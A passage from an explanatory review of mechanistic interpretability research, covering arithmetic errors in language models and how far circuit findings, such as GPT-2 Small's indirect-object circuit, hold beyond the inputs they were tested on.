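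Some evidence supports the first description. Qwen3-4B's column totals were usually right even when its output was wrong. Feucht and colleagues found that in 63% of their tests on wrongly answered month questions, Llama-3.1-8B had the correct sum internally and apparently failed to turn it into the right month. But calling these outputs errors also depends on what the user wanted, as it does when we distinguish a person's competence from their performance.

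A limited input range, of numbers up to 99, describes Llama3.1-8B fairly well. GPT-J may also have a boundary at 100, where its internal states for numbers change abruptly. A limited range describes the larger models less well, because their accuracy declines gradually and GPT-5's depends on divisibility by three. The results with vertical bars suggest that any such range must be defined by the notation as well as the size of the numbers.

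The evidence for a different function is only partial. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that missed carries did not explain the low answers. They think the errors occur because the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall every 10 numbers, so the highest-scoring wrong answers are 10 away from the correct one. This explains the size of the errors, but describing a different function would also require predicting which pairs of numbers produce them.

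Evidence about a model's mechanism can help predict its output on untested inputs. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B's shared adding mechanism is a reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as that mechanism continues to control the output. The model reuses the mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, which is good evidence that it works across subjects but weaker evidence that it works for large numbers. When Feucht and colleagues moved the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model gave higher probability to both 14 and 114, so that state did not fully determine the hundreds digit.

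The word "addition" is easiest to justify for a model that uses a tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually ran a short Python program, and it stayed much more accurate than the other models on long numbers. Its remaining errors came from failing to run a program or from miscopying the result. Since the program added correctly whenever it ran, "addition with errors" describes this system well.

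## Circuits in language models and the inputs on which they were tested

The accounts of how GPT-J adds apply only to the prompts they were based on, and the same limit applies to circuits. A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. The graph's nodes are components such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, and each connection runs from one component to a later one that takes its output as input. A circuit's faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full network's behaviour on the test inputs.

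### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit handles sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. A model can do this task by finding the names, discarding any that appears twice, and outputting the one that remains.

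Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced what one head sends directly to the output with what that head sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell, they counted the head as important. They then looked for heads that influence those heads, and so on towards the input.

The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and its main groups follow the steps of the procedure. Some heads respond at the second "John" and mark the name as repeated. Others carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output. The circuit also includes backup heads, which take over when the name movers are disabled. Disabling all the name movers reduced the preference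 for the right name by only 5%.

To score their circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with an average, a method called mean ablation, and left the feedforward blocks working. They then measured how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit, or 87% of the full model's value.

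A high score does not guarantee a complete explanation. A simpler circuit, without the backup heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. To test for completeness, Wang and colleagues disabled the same heads in their circuit and in the full model and compared the results. When they searched for the sets of heads that made the results differ most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead, and reported that their circuit failed this hardest test.

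Their evidence came from these inputs:

- The test sentences came from 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects that are each a single token.
- The reference sentences used the same templates with three different names, so no name appeared twice.
- The averages came from reference sentences with the same template. A disabled head therefore still supplied whatever all sentences of that template have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.
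- Some evidence came from outside the templates. For example, the heads that detect repeated names also attended to repetitions in random sequences of tokens.

The 87% is an average, so the circuit could fail completely on some sentences. For example, its average lead would be 3.10 if it matched the full model's 3.56 on 90% of sentences and gave the wrong name a lead of 1.04 on the rest.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about sentences outside the templates. If the model finds the right name by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary test sentences. With an extra mention of "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. But the researchers did not fully understand how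 the model processes the longer passages. Some heads also attended to the second "Mary", which cannot happen in the test or reference sentences.

### Sentences on which the circuit fails

To look beyond averages, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, searched for the sentences on which a circuit differs most from the full model. They replaced the signal on each connection outside the circuit with its value on one randomly chosen reference sentence, a method called resample ablation. They then compared the full next-token distributions of the circuit and the model using the KL divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and large if the circuit gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the model.

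The tests covered the indirect-object circuit and two others. The docstring circuit predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes phrases such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. For each task, each of 1,000 test prompts was paired with each of 1,000 reference prompts, giving a million pairs.

| Circuit | Mean divergence, any reference prompt | Worst divergence, any reference prompt | Mean divergence, matched reference prompt |
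|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The last column uses the more restrictive pairs from earlier studies. In the indirect-object task, for example, the reference sentence has the same place and object as the test sentence. This restriction reduced the mean divergence to about a ninth, but the worst matched pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

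The sentences on which the circuit matched the full model worst looked ordinary. For "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's was "them". Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The data contained only eight objects, so the circuit may also do badly on objects that were not tested. The greater-than circuit was more robust: its top answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

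Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that it is fair to use reference sentences with a different place and object, because neither plays any part in Wang and colleagues' explanation. But words from the reference prompt can end up in the answer. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases, the reference prompt was the same one, with a parameter called "file", and the circuit usually answered "file" because components outside the circuit had carried the word over. Those components can therefore affect the answer, which counts against the claim that only the circuit matters. These cases are weaker evidence that they affect the answer on an ordinary run, when they receive no signals from another prompt.

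They also calculated how many samples it takes to bound the divergence on most inputs. With 1,282 independent pairs, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. Like the bound on disagreement rates, this bound applies only to the distribution the pairs were drawn from, and it does not limit the divergence on the worst 5% of inputs.

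### What replaces the rest of the network

The choice of replacement can even change which task a circuit has to perform. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to small changes in how researchers disable the rest of the model and measure the result. Some of these choices have a right answer. For example, if a circuit is a set of connections, the test should disable connections rather than whole components. Other choices depend on the research question. Replacing signals with zeros also removes the information that a name comes next, so the circuit must include the components that decide to output a name. Replacing signals with their averages (mean ablation) can keep that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Two researchers could therefore find different circuits for the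 same sentences and both be right.

A circuit can also have a better faithfulness score than another but match the full model less often. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of the same size. Among circuits that automatic search methods had found in language models, the one with the better score gave the full model's answer on new prompts less often than the other circuit did in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

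Geng and colleagues say the problem arises because the remaining components receive signals that they would not receive on a normal run. When they made controlled changes to the greater-than circuit, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs with signals from other prompts and in 53.4% with zeros. Restoring some of the model's own signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases.

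A circuit produces outputs only once researchers choose a replacement for the rest of the model, so Geng and colleagues' own measure of agreement also depends on that choice. They used signals from other prompts. Some of the reversals also reflect how finely outputs are compared, since the score compares probabilities and the measure of agreement compares answers. In their test, the published indirect-object circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99.00% of the time, even though its probabilities can be far from the model's on particular pairs of sentences.

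### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Researchers often compare circuits to decide whether a model uses one mechanism or several. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this practice by varying the inputs while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten distractor words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the sixth word, whether the words were common or rare.

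They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to how common each word is. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a program that goes through a model's connections, replaces the signal in each with one from a corrupted prompt, and removes the connection if the output barely changes. The corrupted prompts had random words in place of the repeated ones.

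The 75 circuits came from three runs under each of five conditions on five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own band. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

The first two numeric columns below give the overlap between circuits, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either circuit.

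| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy gain on own band | Accuracy gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on one band, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also larger. These structural differences alone might suggest that the models handle rare and common words by different mechanisms.

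The last two columns show a test of that conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared (the shared core) and added those specific to one band. The added connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own, whereas connections that did something special for rare words should have helped mainly with rare words. The same number of random connections added at most 0.028. In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared core lacked.

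An interchange intervention supported the same conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the model's state at the end of one prompt with its state from a prompt that used words from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts used words from the same band.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". On their account, a model has several routes that can do the same job, and small differences in the data determine which one the search keeps. Repeated runs on one band support this. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet a circuit from one run worked equally well on the data from another. A looser test can hide how much circuits leave out. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component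 in the shared core, not just those ACDC selected, raises accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

Finding no specialisation is informative only if the method can detect it where it exists. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant that the network should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant that it should use a memorised table. Seven networks learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired copying and disabling feedforward blocks impaired use of the table, which confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network.

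The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The evidence that frequency makes no difference to the mechanism still has limits:

- The tests could reliably detect an advantage on a circuit's own band only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.
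- Each connection was either in or out of a circuit for the whole prompt, so the tests would miss connections that matter at different positions for different bands. They would also miss differences inside a component.
- The networks in the positive control were small and had a task designed to separate two rules. Competing mechanisms in a real language model may be harder to detect.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the two bands of rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the two bands of more common words, but circuits found on the more common words were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. So even if the model has one mechanism, a circuit found on common words can be a poor description of what the model does with rare ones.

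They repeated the main tests on a grammatical task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Connections specific to one band again helped the other bands nearly as much (94% to 99%). But the circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger, and in four of the five models the circuits for more common words now transferred better.

### Different settings, different circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give the same account of a model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and an account that depends on the analyst would be of little use here. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 Small and the indirect-object task, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about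 where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

The statements differed for 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Some of the variation came from circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still differed when Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of the same size. The choice of score had the largest effect, and the random choice of prompts had almost none.

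Mahale disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections, and the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, about a third of the circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, compared with 963 for the published circuit in Geng and colleagues' version. Circuits that small may be too incomplete to do the task, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits that had kept most of the model's accuracy. The two studies are therefore compatible, because good circuits for a task may be interchangeable even if many reasonable settings produce bad ones.

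Whether two circuits appear similar can also depend on how they are compared. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They compared the circuits in a model with those in a version where most of the weights were zero. The circuits overlapped little when measured by groups of connections, sometimes hardly more than a random baseline. They overlapped a lot when measured by the ten highest-scoring attention heads, but only if a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

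### Earlier illusions

Researchers had already found that the choice of data set can affect how they interpret a network. They often describe a neuron by looking at the sentences that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that when these sentences all come from one corpus, they may suggest a single simple concept even though the neuron encodes something more complex, and that another corpus can suggest a different concept. For instance, a neuron that responds to any number would look like a detector of scores if researchers used only sports reports, and like a detector of quantities if they used only recipes. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal states and partly to the narrow range of English in each corpus. They recommended testing hypotheses on several data sets.

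Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) described a related problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets and completing code, then simplified the networks' internal states, for example by keeping only the main directions in which they vary. The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data but less well on data that differed from it systematically. Sometimes the original handled the new data and the simplified version did not, and sometimes the simplified version did better. In both cases, someone who studied only the simplified version would have wrongly predicted the original's behaviour.

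### The domain of each kind of claim

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful to a model over a data distribution D to the extent that its intermediate values match the model's on inputs from D. This is stricter than Wang and colleagues' definition, which compares only the outputs. Neither definition specifies how D relates to the inputs people care about, and the usual methods cover very different sets of inputs.

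The narrowest claims concern a single run. A trace records the network's internal states on one input, and an attribution graph adds the influences between parts. Lindsey and colleagues used such a graph to analyze how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. The method fixes the attention patterns at their values for that prompt, so the graph does not explain why the model attends where it does. They also tested individual parts on other sums, which extends their descriptions of those parts but not the graph.

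How far findings from one prompt extend to others has to be tested. The company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B that help it answer a riddle about *The Lion King*. Without them, the model answered "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied three smaller models on similar questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they have on a simpler question whose answer is "Simba". This made the models prefer that intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

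Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. The effects carried over to rephrasings of the same question, but the neurons had little effect on other questions.

In another experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing. The neurons affected the answer, but there was no sign that they held information about the particular city.

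Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues described in 2022, uses a whole data set to test a hypothesis that specifies which facts about the input matter to each part of the network. The experimenter replaces each part's state with its state on another input for which those facts are the same. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

For example, in the textbook XOR network, ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1), the first unit's value is 1 on (0, 1) and 2 on (1, 1). Under the hypothesis that this unit represents only whether at least one input is 1, we can swap these values. The swap changes the output for (0, 1) from 1 to 2, which counts against the hypothesis if we compare raw outputs, but not if we treat any output above 0.5 as "yes". The hypothesis that the unit counts the 1s passes either way, as it did in the interchange test.

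An analysis of weights alone needs no data set, so it can cover the widest domain. For example, the weights of the other XOR network show that it computes |a − b| for every pair of real numbers. In language models, researchers can usually analyse only one component in this way. Wang and colleagues combined the weights of each name mover head with the model's early internal state for a name, and found that the head would copy the name in over 95% of cases. This is evidence that the heads copy names in general, but it does not establish when they attend to a name.

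| Kind of claim | Inputs that the evidence covers | What could extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of one run | That input | Runs on other inputs |
| Attribution graph | One prompt, with its attention patterns | Graphs for other prompts, and interventions on the model itself |
| Circuit for a template | Sentences from the template, on average, with a particular replacement for the rest of the model | Other templates and a search for the worst cases |
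| Description of a feature or neuron from a corpus | Similar texts, especially those that activate it strongly | Other corpora and texts that activate it weakly |
| Causal scrubbing on a data set | That data set, on average, with the mixed internal states that scrubbing creates | Other data sets |
| Analysis of weights alone | Every input to the part analysed | Evidence about which inputs the rest of the network sends it |

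### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, object that researchers often report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it showed that the proposed mechanism causes the behaviour. They propose that any paper that makes a causal claim should name the method that supports the claim, list its assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

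For the indirect-object circuit, Lin and Liu would list three assumptions: that the circuit contains every route by which the model does the task, that replacing states does not activate unused routes, and that the difference between the two names' logits captures the behaviour.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. They then had two people assess 30 papers, and again found no such section. However, the larger survey covered only abstracts and basic details, so it can't show what the full papers contain. Papers can also disclose assumptions without a dedicated section. Wang and colleagues had no such section, but they tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the test.

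None of the three assumptions concerns the choice of inputs, so a paper could state them all and still leave readers unsure whether its circuit applies to other sentences. Stating the domain would take a line or two. For the indirect-object circuit, this would mean mentioning the 15 templates, the reference sentences with three names and the averages within each template.

Some people see interpretability as engineering, and Lin and Liu reply that a paper can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims. Others think it is too early for formal standards, and Lin and Liu reply that the experiments already need these assumptions. They accept that the new sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to check that the sections have substance.

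A claim about one distribution is enough for many purposes. If a company uses a model only to fill in one standard letter, evidence from that letter's template covers the deployment distribution, and how the circuit behaves on other text doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues compare narrow studies like theirs to research on model organisms in biology, where detailed work on one species leads to discoveries about others. Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a single output is useful for product assurance and compliance, but consider it limited as science. They point out that most circuit studies cover one model, so researchers usually don't know whether the same circuit exists in a larger version or one trained from a different seed.

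Two analysts who study the same template may still give contradictory accounts, so a narrow domain does not remove the problem that Mahale found. A narrow domain is also not enough when other people choose the inputs, because attackers look for unusual cases. A training process that rewards a model for exploiting another model's mistakes can search for them too. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that in these situations a circuit must describe the model's behaviour on every input. The indirect-object circuit does not meet this standard even on sentences about a kiss or a basketball.
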